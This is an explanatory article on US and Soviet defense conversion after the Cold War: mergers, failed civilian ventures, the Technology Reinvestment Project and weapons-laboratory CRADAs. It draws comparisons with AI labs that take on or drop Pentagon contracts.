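# Lessons from defense conversion for AI labs moving into and out of military work

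## What defense conversion was, and why it is compared with AI labs

Defense conversion is the movement of people, plants and research from military to civilian use. The United States went through it after the Second World War, the Korean War and the Vietnam War. It happened again after about 1990, when the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for the weapons that American and Soviet factories had been making for forty years. Arms makers and weapons laboratories then had to find other work, shrink or close. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now mostly moving in the opposite direction. They began with civilian products and have since taken on military customers, though some have given up or lost that work.

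### The terms

*Defense Companies*, a chapter of the US Office of Technology Assessment's (1992) study for Congress on falling defense budgets, distinguishes conversion from diversification. A firm converts when it uses its own workforce and know-how to make civilian products, as Boeing's helicopter division did when it began building trolley cars in the 1970s. It diversifies when it adds civilian business while keeping its military business, as the aircraft maker Grumman did when it bought a bus manufacturer.

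A dual-use technology, such as satellite navigation, has both civilian and military uses. Spin-off is the transfer of military technology into civilian products. For example, a Raytheon engineer developed the microwave oven from military radar. Spin-on is the transfer of civilian technology into military use. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) was relying on spin-on in July 2025 when it engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

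Defense dependence is the share of an organization's revenue that comes from military customers. A company-wide figure can understate how much one division depends on military work, as it did at General Electric. In 1989 GE ranked third among US prime contractors, firms that sell complete systems directly to a defense ministry and buy parts from subcontractors. All its government sales made up only about a sixth of its revenue in 1990, but its aerospace division was essentially a defense company. That division employed 7,800 of the 41,000 workers around Pittsfield, Massachusetts, in 1986 and fewer than 3,000 by 1991, and GE's healthy civilian sales did little to help the town.

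Retained capacity is a company's ability to resume weapons work after it has moved to civilian work. Ingalls Shipbuilding in Mississippi, for example, turned to oil rigs, rail cars and ship repair when its big Navy contracts wound down in the late 1970s. It went back to mostly defense work when the Reagan administration set out to build a 600-ship fleet.

Safety culture means the shared habits and incentives that determine whether people in an organization report, heed and fix hazards. When Boeing built trolley cars for Boston, its incentives worked against safety. The company accepted a schedule with no time for thorough testing and reworked cars on the production line to avoid penalties. The cars had brake trouble within weeks of entering service.

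Proliferation is the spread of military capability to states or groups that did not have it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, Western countries supplied Iraq with advanced aircraft and with components for missile guidance, nuclear weapons and chemical weapons.

### How large the cuts were

American defense spending reached its post-Vietnam peak in 1987, at $409.2 billion or 7.2 percent of GDP. By 1996 it had fallen by $94.3 billion in real terms, to 4.6 percent of GDP, and 2.5 million defense-related jobs had been lost, according to Thomson (1998) in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review*. About a million of those jobs were in government, including the armed forces, and the other 1.5 million were in private firms.

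That is a fall of a little under a quarter in total spending. Arms makers fared much worse, because the Pentagon cut weapons purchases more sharply than its overall budget. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Defense Industry* (1997) that procurement outlays in fiscal 1995 were 52 percent below 1987 in constant dollars. Over the decade to 1997-98, the drop was about 60 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Arming the Future Press Release* (1999) described a crisis for the military industrial complex.

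But spending started from an unusually high level. GAO also calculated that procurement outlays averaged $76.3 billion a year in 1990-95, still 10 percent above the Cold War average. The wider economy was also large enough to absorb many displaced defense workers. In 1992 the Office of Technology Assessment projected a loss of up to 2.5 million defense jobs between 1991 and 2001, or about 0.2 percent of the employed workforce a year. It warned that some communities would suffer far more than the average.

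Estimates of the size of the Soviet defense industry vary widely. *Reevaluating U.S. Defense Conversion Assistance to Russia* (2013) gives estimates of 2,000 to 4,000 factories and research facilities and 6.5 to 14 million workers at the industry's height. The American industry had 1.4 to 1.9 million workers at the end of the Cold War. One likely reason for the wide Soviet range is that the industry had no clear boundary, since almost all its plants also made consumer goods. In *Economic Conversion in Perspective*, Marshall Goldman, an economist at Wellesley College, and Ethan Kapstein of Harvard cite a report that 40 percent of the sector's output in 1989 was civilian, and another that predominantly military factories built 95 percent of the country's refrigerators. Goldman and Kapstein are also one side of the dispute described below.

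Russia then cut spending on weapons and military equipment by about 68 percent in 1992, somewhat more than the United States cut in ten years. First Deputy Defense Minister Andrei Kokoshin gave the Russian figure in an interview with *Izvestia*, translated by JPRS (1993), a US government translation service. By 1997 employment in the defense plants had dropped from eight million to 2.3 million, and their military output had fallen to 9 percent of its 1991 level, according to a Harvard talk by Julian Cooper of Birmingham University that the Jamestown Foundation summarized in *Russian Defense Industry*. Cooper said the plants' civilian production had also fallen, to 27 percent, so on the whole they had not replaced their lost military work with civilian work.

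### Converting the plant, or letting it go

Whether that counts as a failure of conversion depends on what conversion is supposed to save. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University and a leading American advocate of conversion, wanted to save the plant and its workers. In *Two Futures for the American Economy*, written around 1989, he defined economic conversion as designing and carrying out the change from military to civilian use of the labor force, factories, machinery, laboratories and bases that serve the armed forces.

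Melman wanted alternative-use committees to plan the conversion. He told *Multinational Monitor* that a bill from Representative Ted Weiss would require one at every factory, laboratory and base with a hundred or more people serving the Pentagon. Management and labor would sit on the committee together, with full access to the enterprise's data, and would plan new products, job skills and production layouts before the military contracts ended. Melman wanted planning to start early because, he argued, cuts without plans would disrupt millions of lives, and the backlash in Congress would then kill the cuts. He called conversion planning the "missing link" between reversing the arms race and rebuilding American industry.

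Melman rejected dual-use production as a substitute for conversion. He considered putting civilian work into a military plant "false conversion" because he thought it would bring into the civilian economy the habits of an industry that runs up its costs. In *America Can Turn Civilian, Successfully* (1992), he wanted federal departments to coordinate conversion but leave the redesign of each facility to the people who knew it.

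Markusen and Hill (1992), in *Converting the Cold War Economy*, were on the same side but worried more about who would buy the new products. They proposed requiring firms to have a conversion plan to receive military contracts, and wanted the government to fund new public missions, such as mass transit and renewable energy, that converting firms could bid on. They expected firms to find conversion difficult because, behind what they called a "wall of separation" from commercial markets, defense companies had developed ways of planning, producing and selling that civilian customers would not reward.

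Goldman and Kapstein had much the same low opinion of defense firms' commercial abilities but drew the opposite conclusion. Because the firms were bad at civilian business and civilian markets already had plenty of able competitors, they saw little to gain from coaxing the firms into them. They used "conversion" to mean a change across the whole economy, in which workers and capital leave arms production and move to wherever they are most productive, often in new companies and industries. They allowed that some plants do convert, but thought the number was probably "statistically insignificant." They wanted governments to keep up demand, retrain workers, and stop giving people false hopes that their plant would survive.

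They illustrated the point with French naval shipyards after the Algerian War. The yards in Brittany looked technically easier to convert than those on the Mediterranean, but the Mediterranean yards did better because their region was growing. Some became marinas or repaired yachts, and some workers found jobs in tourism.

This argument fits Russia poorly, as its proponents recognized. Russian workers could not move to a new city because housing was lacking, their medical care and day care were tied to their jobs at a particular plant, and the economy was shrinking, so there were few other uses for labor and capital. Goldman and Kapstein ended up recommending aid to defense-dependent regions, a small step back toward Melman's position.

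Some of this dispute is about facts, mainly whether a defense firm can learn civilian business if it has enough notice and help. The rest is about what counts as success. If an arms plant closes and its engineers all find work at a telephone company, Melman would call this a failure, while Goldman and Kapstein would call it a success. Anyone judging an AI lab faces the same choice between asking whether the company still sells to the military and asking where its people and technology ended up, and the answers can easily differ.

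### The comparison with AI labs

As of December 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI supply the US military, and all three have models on the Pentagon's AI portal, which ChatGPT and Grok joined at the end of August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). By contrast, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers, with a target of October, after a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on military use.

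An AI lab that leaves military work is in roughly the same position as an arms maker converting to civilian production. When a lab enters military work, it goes through the process in reverse, taking on the military customer and the contracting habits that arms makers had trouble giving up.

Newcomers to defense work also describe a historical link between defense conversion and AI labs. In the fall of 1993 William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, told about two dozen defense executives after a dinner at the Pentagon to plan for permanently lower spending. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, dates the split between commercial innovation and defense from that evening. Palantir does a great deal of business with the Pentagon, so Sankar has an interest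 in this account. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations put more weight on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which absorbed the money and attention that new technology would have needed.

Four features of defense conversion could plausibly apply to AI labs: dependence on one customer, the separation of military from civilian staff, capacity that remains after a company leaves military work, and the movement of people and know-how.

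**Dependence on one customer.** *Defense Industry Consolidation*, Senate testimony by David Cooper of the GAO (1998), calls the Pentagon the "single customer" for many defense products. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Pentagon imposed accounting and audit rules unknown in the commercial world, and skill in meeting them did not help a firm in civilian markets and probably hurt it. The AI labs are far less dependent on the Pentagon. The *Bulletin* counted over $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked in a year for nine AI firms, a wider group than the four named above, out of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. But a company with low overall dependence can still be highly dependent in one place, as General Electric was in Pittsfield. A customer can also influence how a product behaves. The US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, according to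 records described by Biddle (2026) in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

Defense firms differed in how far they separated military and civilian work. Raytheon was about half military and half civilian by 1990, but its executives stressed that the halves were separate, and few employees moved between them. As the Vietnam War wound down, the company dismissed 8,000 people, mostly from defense plants, even though it had been buying civilian businesses for years. Rockwell Collins, which makes aircraft electronics, shared research between the two sides and little else, while GE Aircraft Engines combined everything except marketing. Classified work pushes an AI lab toward Raytheon's arrangement, since only staff with clearances can see it. That matters for safety culture if the people who would notice a hazard don't have clearances.

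Ingalls kept its shipyard and part of its skilled workforce through the lean years, though employment fell from 25,000 to 12,000. An AI lab that stops selling to the military may lose very little capacity, because it still has the model and most of the people who built it.

**Movement of people and know-how.** Much of what a weapons team knows is tacit knowledge, skill learned by practice that nobody can fully write down, and the Office of Technology Assessment feared it would disappear as teams broke up. Sometimes it moved to a new company instead. In 1969 six engineers left General Electric with 20 lab workers and the patent on a device for detecting submarines by their diesel smoke, and founded Environment One, which used the technology to monitor air pollution. Such movement seems more worrying when the buyer is a foreign army. AI labs also have model weights, the numbers that make up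 a trained model, which no arms maker had to deal with. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the people who made it.

The comparison has two weak points. The hardest problem for a converting arms maker was finding civilian customers and learning to please them, but AI labs are primarily commercial and had those customers before they worked with the Pentagon. The arms makers also turned to civilian work because their main customer had stopped buying, whereas the labs are making their choices while military demand for AI is growing.

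The products also differ. Tank plants and car plants have separate sites and tools, so people can see when a firm has moved from one to the other. An AI lab can serve a hospital, a bank and an army with the same model, and has no military production line to close when it leaves military work. The difference is one of degree, since the Pentagon has begun deploying versions of the leading models tuned for military use. But these versions start from existing models, and the civilian business pays most of the cost of building those models.

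## American arms makers after 1990

The largest American arms makers responded to the cuts of the 1990s mostly by merging and staying in defense. According to *Defense Companies*, the options they saw in 1991 were to shrink, sell more weapons abroad, buy a civilian business, sell to other parts of the government, or develop civilian products of their own. Most ranked that last option, known as conversion, lowest. But many of the plants that made parts for them already sold more to civilian customers than to the military.

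### Shrinking, exporting and merging

General Dynamics, which built F-16 fighters, tanks and submarines, chose to shrink. It called itself a "pure-play" defense firm and planned to cut its workforce from 105,400 in 1987 to 63,000 by the end of 1994. It halved its planned research spending. In 1991 it announced that it would sell Cessna, the small-aircraft maker it had bought five years earlier. It also planned to raise dividends, and it tied the bonuses of about 25 top executives to the share price. The bonuses were roughly three times base pay in 1991, and the board dropped the plan that November.

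Almost every large defense company also wanted to export more. When the Office of Technology Assessment asked company officials how the government could soften the effects of the cuts, most put looser arms export controls first. General Dynamics took a fighter sale in South Korea from McDonnell Douglas by offering a lower price and more of the underlying technology. So falling demand at home gave firms a reason to spread military capability abroad.

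The Pentagon encouraged mergers. In WBUR's *The last supper* (2023), Norman Augustine, who headed the aerospace firm Martin Marietta in 1993, describes a Pentagon dinner that year, which he called "a last supper" when a reporter asked him about it the next day. William Perry showed the executives a chart of how many suppliers the Pentagon could afford for each kind of equipment. In seven of the sixteen categories, it could afford only one. As Augustine remembers it, the officials left it to the executives to decide who would merge and who would go. Defense News' *30 years william perry reshaping the industry* (2016) describes the message more bluntly, as an ultimatum.

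Perry also offered to have the Pentagon reimburse companies for some of the cost of restructuring after a merger. Because restructuring meant firing people, the policy became known as "payoffs for layoffs" (Mullins 2025, *The Myths of the Last Supper*).

During the 1990s the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors fell from 51 to 5, by the official count in the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The five were Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The same study counted American suppliers by type of weapon:

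| Type of weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |

These are counts of companies, and many factories survived under a new name. Augustine said that Lockheed Martin alone combined about 17 organizations, but he also said that the aerospace industry lost 40 percent of its employees in three years. The government grew warier of mergers in July 1997, when the new head of the Justice Department's antitrust division promised to do whatever was necessary to preserve competition.

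The dinner probably did not cause all this. Donald Yockey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under the first President Bush, had told defense executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable. Martin Marietta's purchase of General Electric's aerospace division became public that November, before Perry took office. Mullins, a former Pentagon adviser, cites two studies that play down the Pentagon's part. Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield concluded that the industry would have consolidated without the Pentagon's explicit approval. Nayantara Hensel found that defense mergers followed mergers in the wider economy more closely than they followed military spending.

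The Department of Defense cites figures that suggest budgets played a larger role. Defense mergers averaged $10 to $11 billion a year when military spending was falling, and $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after 9/11. Both accounts could be right, since the cuts of the 1990s coincided with a wave of mergers in other industries. The Pentagon probably sped up the consolidation. When antitrust officials raised objections to the General Electric deal, Augustine told Perry that if he wanted the industry to consolidate, he had better tell his friends in government to cooperate.

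Mullins also rejects Shyam Sankar's view that the dinner cut the Pentagon off from commercial technology. She blames the Pentagon's buying problems more on high barriers to entry, secrecy and the government's loss of skilled buyers.

The merging firms had become more dependent on defense during the 1980s. Foreign competition and a recession reduced their civilian orders while Reagan's buildup brought in military ones. The military bought 43 percent of American aircraft output in 1977 and 66 percent in 1985. Its share of shipbuilding and repair had reached 93 percent. When military orders fell too, many of these firms had little civilian business left to expand.

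### Why they avoided civilian products

Arms makers also remembered earlier attempts to move into civilian products. After 1945, aircraft companies made aluminum canoes, kitchen appliances, buses, radio cabinets, toys and motor scooters. With minor exceptions, these ventures failed, according to *The Jetmakers*, a history of the industry. Raytheon's early attempts at television and semiconductors mostly failed to pay off too.

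Grumman's buses failed more publicly. Grumman had bought the bus maker Flxible from Rohr, an aircraft supplier that lost money on subway cars. Flxible's new Model 870 went into production in April 1978, and more than 30 cities ordered it. Atlanta bought the first 134, at about $95,000 each, and had trouble with parts including the air conditioning and the engine mounts. By December 1980 New York had taken all 637 of its new buses off the road because the frames underneath were cracking, as Time reported.

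New York withdrew the buses for good in 1984 and stored them in a fenced lot at an Army terminal under 24-hour guard. The federal government had paid 80 percent of the price, about $74 million. But GAO's *New York City Transit Authority's Withdrawal of Its Grumman Flxible Buses* (1984) reports that about 60 percent of the other transit systems that answered a survey were generally satisfied with theirs.

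Grumman bought an existing business but still tested too little, the same mistake Boeing had made with its Boston trolleys. Boeing learned from that mistake and modified the trolleys it delivered to San Francisco, which proved reliable. Its contract for 200 elevated-railway cars in Chicago left plenty of time for testing, and those cars worked well for years. By then Boeing had solved the engineering problems, but it had lost tens of millions of dollars on the Boston contract, and it left the business.

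The usual explanations for such failures concerned business habits more than engineering. Under a cost-plus contract, the Pentagon pays a company's costs and adds a fee, so high costs do the company little harm. *Are Defense and Non-Defense Manufacturing Practices All That Different?* (Kelley and Watkins, 1998) discusses work by the economist William Rogerson, who argued that the pricing rules could even reward inefficiency. Accountants usually spread a company's overhead across its products in proportion to the direct labor in each. If the price of a weapon depends on its cost, a weapon that takes more labor will recover more of the overhead. The company therefore has a reason to keep the work labor-intensive and put off buying better machines.

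A Pentagon review in 1976 found that defense contractors used only 42 percent as much capital equipment per dollar of sales as durable goods makers in general. But the Pentagon also used fixed-price contracts, which the Reagan administration favored, so cost-plus accounting can be only part of the explanation.

Arms makers also had little idea how to sell to ordinary customers. In Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder*, Albert Kelley, a management dean at Boston College, described the government market as "about an inch wide and a mile deep." Commercial firms make small sales to many buyers, and he thought this was the hardest thing for an aerospace company to learn. Raytheon, for example, had a working commercial microwave oven by the late 1950s but sold it mostly to hospitals and restaurants. "We knew almost nothing about commercial marketing," a Raytheon executive said. The company made no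 serious effort to lower the price for households until 1965, when it bought Amana, a refrigerator company, and gave it the job.

Engineers used to military specifications tended to make things too well. *The Jetmakers* lists high precision among the barriers that kept firms from leaving aerospace, because most civilian buyers did not need it and would not pay for it. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Dual Use Research Project Report* (1996) gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War. The satellite navigation receiver that the military originally wanted would have cost $34,000 and taken about 18 months to deliver. The military instead bought commercial receivers for $1,300 each, which arrived immediately and weighed about a sixth as much but did not match all of its performance.

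Many firms also ran their military work in separate divisions, partly to keep the Pentagon's rules from raising costs on the civilian side. That made sense while military orders were plentiful, but when orders fell, the separation left firms with many engineers and managers who had never dealt with a civilian customer.

Murray Weidenbaum's *Strategies for Diversification of Defense/Space Companies* (1967) offered guidelines for firms that wanted to use their skills in other markets. By 1992, after chairing Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, he was much more pessimistic. According to The American Prospect's critical review of his later book, he concluded that military contractors were best at making weapons and should simply shrink if they couldn't sell enough of them. Many executives had reached the same view.

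### Plants that served both markets

Maryellen Kelley and Todd Watkins thought this view relied too much on evidence from a few big firms. Researchers had written a lot about the prime contractors, but in 35 years nobody had systematically compared plants that did defense work with plants that didn't.

Kelley and Watkins began with 21 industries that depend heavily on machining, the cutting and shaping of metal with precision tools. These industries included aircraft, missiles, engines and motor vehicles, and they supplied about half of the durable goods purchased for defense. The researchers sampled equal numbers of plants from five size classes, then weighted the answers to represent the whole sector. In 1991 they surveyed 1,124 plants, of which 973 were still manufacturing and doing machining. The response rate was 91 percent.

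An estimated 48.8 percent of the plants in these industries, or nearly 40,000, did defense work, with a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. Among these plants, the median share of output going to defense was only 15 percent, and four out of five sold more than half of their output to civilian customers. Nearly two-thirds did defense work only as suppliers to the Pentagon's contractors.

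Kelley and Watkins repeated the calculation by value to check whether a few large, specialized plants did most of the weapons work. Plants that sold at least 80 percent of their output to defense made about a third of the sector's military goods by value, while plants that did mostly civilian work made more than half.

The survey measured sales, so it could not show whether a plant kept its military and civilian work separate. To find out, the researchers visited some plants, including Electroid in New Jersey, which made brakes and clutches for photocopiers, industrial robots and the Apache helicopter. A worker there could spend an hour on a military job and the next hour on a part for industrial machinery. Blue bins held parts for nuclear, aerospace and military customers, and tan bins held everything else. Every component maker the researchers studied used the same people and equipment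 for both kinds of work. But they picked these cases themselves, so this evidence is weaker than the survey's.

They also found that the defense plants were technically ahead. Sixty-six percent had computer-controlled machine tools, compared with 50 percent of the plants that did no defense work. In *Study finds defense contractors adjust readily to changes*, MIT News' summary of an earlier paper from the same research, they allow that so much mixing might reflect the weakness of American commercial producers in the 1980s as well as the strength of the defense plants.

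The survey left out electronics, communications equipment, computers, shipbuilding and tanks. Kelley and Watkins declined to speculate about that half of the industry, and noted that tanks and ships are among its most defense-dependent products. Their data also come from 1991, before the deepest cuts.

Their findings are consistent with the stories of failed buses because prime contractors and parts makers do different work. The primes mainly do final assembly. At the Fort Worth plant that built the F-16, managers estimated that subcontracts made up more than 70 percent of the aircraft's cost. A factory can make worm gears for both Navy ships and printing presses because the gears are much alike, but the F-16 has no civilian version. Most large contractors also did not depend heavily on defense. Of 67 publicly traded contractors, only nine made half or more of their sales to the Pentagon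 at the height of the buildup. Those nine included General Dynamics, McDonnell Douglas, Martin Marietta and Grumman, whose troubles did a lot to shape opinion.

Having civilian customers is also different from replacing military ones. A plant with a 15 percent defense share has little to convert. The survey shows that thousands of plants could do both kinds of work, but it doesn't show that a plant heavily dependent on defense could take up civilian work. Kelley and Watkins cite a later GAO survey of small aerospace suppliers in California, which found that 94 percent stayed in business between 1992 and 1995. That is encouraging, although the suppliers that survived may still have shrunk a great deal.

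An AI lab that sells one model to all its customers is more like Electroid than General Dynamics, at least until classified work requires a separate team.

Some large firms also managed to combine military and commercial work. Hughes Aircraft, which belonged to General Motors, was regularly among the ten largest defense contractors and was also a leading supplier of commercial satellites. Its former chief executive Albert Wheelon explained that the same engineering and manufacturing divisions served every spacecraft program, so Hughes could move people and parts between programs as needed. In 1994 Hughes started DirecTV, which broadcast television by satellite to homes and grew into one of the country's largest pay-television companies. But Hughes had been building communications satellites since the 1960s, so it had decades of experience with civilian customers before the military cuts.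 Grumman lacked that experience when it bought a bus company.

### The Technology Reinvestment Project

The Clinton administration tried to encourage this kind of mixing with public money. Its main program was the Technology Reinvestment Project, which the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), ran from 1993. *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996) describes the project's aim as bringing commercial and military industry closer together, to make weapons cheaper and American companies more competitive. Congress had added other goals, including high-wage jobs, retraining for displaced workers and help for small firms.

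David Cooper's testimony for the GAO, *Technology Reinvestment Project* (1995), describes how the project awarded money. ARPA chose broad fields of technology and invited proposals. Teams led by companies, often with a university or a government laboratory as a partner, competed for the money. The companies had to pay part of the cost, as a sign that they intended to develop a product. In the first round they also had to show evidence that the technology could support itself commercially within five years, without more federal money. The winners generally signed flexible agreements instead of standard Pentagon contracts, because ARPA wanted firms that would otherwise avoid government work.

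One team led by the electronics firm Loral received support to develop cheaper infrared sensors. The military's existing sensors needed cooling units that made them too expensive to issue to ordinary soldiers. If firefighters and factories bought uncooled sensors in large numbers, the price would fall and the Army could afford many more. The project cost $11.5 million, including the companies' share.

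The goals could also conflict, as they did in another project. Hi-Shear Technology made explosive devices for spacecraft and weapons, and ARPA wanted to keep the company's specialists in work. Hi-Shear proposed using the same technology in tools for freeing people from wrecked cars. Partway through, it decided one tool would work better without explosives, and ARPA cut the project's funding by $254,000. Hi-Shear still made and sold two metal cutters. This was a reasonable result for a company looking for civilian customers, but it did less to preserve the military skill that ARPA was paying for.

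Critics in Congress thought the project had drifted too far from military needs. ARPA had not scored proposals against each of the national security objectives in the law, and the armed services had no seat on the council that ran the competitions. Cooper and his colleagues picked 11 projects at random and judged that six clearly served a military need and five did so only indirectly. In September 1994 Congress required the services to join the council and help evaluate proposals. The following April it required that they hold a majority on the selection panels and that the Pentagon report the military purpose of every new award. It also cut the project's 1995 funding. ARPA responded by dropping its projects on manufacturing education and on spreading existing technology.

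Supporters of conversion, by contrast, complained that the government spent too little on it. The American Prospect described the program as well designed but badly underfunded, and argued that the roughly $2 billion officially set aside for conversion was tiny beside the subsidies for arms exports and mergers. The project also offered little to the largest contractors, who were protecting their existing markets. It did little for workers about to lose their jobs, because a technology it funded might take five years to sell.

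The Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) held its last competition in fiscal year 1995. By then it had awarded nearly $1 billion in three rounds, according to SSTI's *TRP Review Finds Benefits*. DARPA managed the remaining work until 1997, and the Pentagon carried the approach into newer dual-use programs.

SSTI also summarized a review of 112 of the 133 technology development projects. A third of the technologies had moved into military use, compared with an estimated 18 percent for ordinary Pentagon research. A third were already on the commercial market, and the reviewers expected another 61 percent to get there soon. These are good results, but DARPA paid for the review, which left out the education projects and those meant to spread existing technology.

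The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, which carried out that review, had earlier convened a panel of retired military officers and industry experts, also with DARPA money. The panel concluded that companies had joined mainly for the commercial market and that cost-sharing was essential, and it wanted steadier funding. In a separate history of the project, the institute cautioned that its statistics on applicants and staff "do not support any real measures of success or failure."

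The evidence suggests that the project was better at bringing commercial technology to the Pentagon ("spin-on") than at moving arms makers into civilian work ("conversion"). In 2022, the Department of Defense was still recommending flexible agreements as a way to attract new suppliers.

### Selling the weapons business

Companies with large civilian businesses could also leave the arms business by getting rid of their weapons divisions. In 1990 Honeywell, best known for thermostats and industrial controls, turned most of its weapons business into a separate company, Alliant Techsystems, and gave the shares to its own shareholders. Business people also call this a spin-off, in a different sense of the word.

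Alliant kept making torpedoes and ammunition, and became one of the US military's main ammunition suppliers. Its successor has belonged to Northrop Grumman since 2018. Peace activists in Minneapolis, who had campaigned for years against Honeywell's cluster bombs, later moved their protests to Alliant. Honeywell itself kept making electronics for military aircraft.

General Electric sold its aerospace division to Martin Marietta in 1993 for about $3 billion. According to *Defense Companies*, the division made radars, guidance systems, communications satellites and Aegis, the system that defends Navy fleets against air attack. Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed in 1995 to form Lockheed Martin, which still supplies Aegis to the Navy. General Electric gave up only part of its military work, because it kept its engine business, which sold to the Air Force as well as to airlines.

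Hughes had succeeded with satellites, but its owner, General Motors, still transferred Hughes's missile and defense electronics business to Raytheon in 1997. Raytheon also bought the defense business of Texas Instruments that year.

Each sale reduced the seller's role in making weapons but did not eliminate the capability. The sales also moved weapons work into firms with less civilian business. General Electric was mainly a commercial company, while Martin Marietta was one of the nine large contractors that depended on the Pentagon for at least half of their sales. The engineers who worked on Aegis still had the same customer, but their new employer depended on that customer much more.

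## Weapons laboratories that took on civilian work

General Electric and Honeywell could sell or spin off their weapons divisions, but the US government kept its three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and encouraged them to work with civilian industry. In 1993 they had a combined annual budget of $3.4 billion and more than 24,000 staff, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defense Conversion* (1993). Los Alamos and Livermore were rivals in designing nuclear warheads, and Sandia engineered the weapons that carried them. The Energy Department owned all three but hired contractors to run them.

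The weapons laboratories' central job was shrinking, and in 1993 nobody was designing a new American nuclear weapon. Figures in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* show that spending on weapons research, development and testing fell from $1.25 billion in 1988 to just under $1 billion in 1993, in 1993 dollars, but the laboratories' total budget stayed at about $3.4 billion. Funding to clean up radioactive and chemical waste from weapons production replaced much of the lost weapons funding, rising from about $42 million in 1988 to roughly $350 million in 1993, before adjusting for inflation.

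The laboratories had diversified once before. In the early 1970s, as the Vietnam War wound down and relations with the Soviet Union improved, weapons budgets shrank and Sandia laid off employees for the first time. The Carter administration then paid for research on solar power, energy conservation and synthetic fuels. By 1979-80 defense work made up only about half of Los Alamos's budget, 60 percent of Livermore's and 70 percent of Sandia's. Because of Reagan's buildup, the laboratories went back to weapons and dropped some of their energy programs.

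Oak Ridge, an Energy Department laboratory in Tennessee that did less weapons work, had tried to diversify on its own initiative. In the 1960s its director, Alvin Weinberg, held seminars to find large national problems that suited his staff, and the laboratory took up desalination, civil defense, biology and environmental research. The Atomic Energy Commission had paid for all of the laboratory's work in 1960, and by 1974 other agencies paid for 15 percent. No new sponsor was as generous or as undemanding as the commission, and Weinberg's ambitious programs ended up as collections of small projects. The national laboratories changed most when a president or Congress decided to fund different work.

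### Sharing research with companies

In the 1990s Congress wanted the laboratories to help American companies compete with foreign ones. Its favored tool was the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and a company share research. Congress created CRADAs in 1986 and extended them to contractor-run laboratories, including the three weapons laboratories, in 1989.

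The laboratory contributes staff, equipment and facilities, and the company contributes money, staff or equipment. The laboratory may not pay the company. In the early 1990s the Energy Department usually covered up to half of a project's cost by funding the laboratory's share. The company can own the resulting patents, while the government keeps a free license for its own use. By law, the work must fit the laboratory's mission, and the laboratory must give preference to small businesses and to companies that agree to manufacture in the United States.

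Getting an agreement signed could take a long time. Schacht and McLoughlin (1998), in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, report that the Energy Department took over a year to write its rules and change the contracts of the companies and universities that ran its laboratories. Headquarters then had 90 days to review a plan of the joint work and another 30 to review the agreement. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (1993) found that the Army and the National Institute of Standards and Technology managed with much less supervision. Energy Department officials told GAO that they had kept tight control partly because the laboratories had a tradition of keeping outsiders away from secret weapons technology, and partly because GAO and others had criticized them earlier for supervising their contractors too loosely.

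For *Improving the effectiveness of public-private R&D collaboration* (1998), Rose Marie Ham and David Mowery interviewed laboratory and company staff on five joint projects at Livermore, which ranged from less than $1 million to more than $20 million. Mowery later summarized the results in *Using Cooperative Research and Development Agreements as S&T Indicators*. Laboratory and company researchers would informally agree on a goal, then wait months for the Energy Department's approval, because most Livermore teams could not start without it. By the time the money arrived, the goal had often changed.

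The projects also tended to end too early. Livermore's staff often had to stop after demonstrating a prototype because the budget had run out. Turning a prototype into something a factory can make still takes a lot of difficult engineering, and some staff kept helping the company informally, without funding. Companies with small projects had trouble getting any of the senior engineers' time, because the laboratory's overhead made it so expensive. One small company had set unrealistic goals, and its product failed commercially.

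*Collaborative R&D*, an article on the same research in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds that all the companies thought the laboratory had unique capabilities. But many of its staff knew little about commercial users, and projects far from its historic work were often less successful. Most of the companies did not care much about patents, yet negotiations over patent rights delayed the agreements. Five early projects at one laboratory are limited evidence, and the Energy Department later changed some of the policies that had caused trouble. Still, Livermore's engineers had much the same trouble with commercial customers as the arms makers that tried to sell buses.

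### The rush to sign agreements

CRADAs multiplied anyway. Mowery's figures cover all the Energy Department's laboratories, including those that did no weapons work:

| Fiscal year | Active CRADAs | Federal spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 582 | $176 million |
| 1994 | 1,094 | $260 million |
| 1995 | 1,392 | $346 million |
| 1996 | 1,677 | $251 million |
| 1997 | 963 | $149 million |
| 1998 | 868 | $110 million |

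*Senate Report 107-30* noted that funding for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) in the Energy Department's defense programs had fallen dramatically, and that the number of new agreements had halved between 1995 and 1998. In 1993 the Clinton administration and many members of Congress had hoped to spend $500 million to $1 billion a year. The decline seems to have had more to do with money than with any general loss of interest in federal laboratories, since the Defense Department's active CRADAs rose from 365 in 1993 to 1,424 in 1998.

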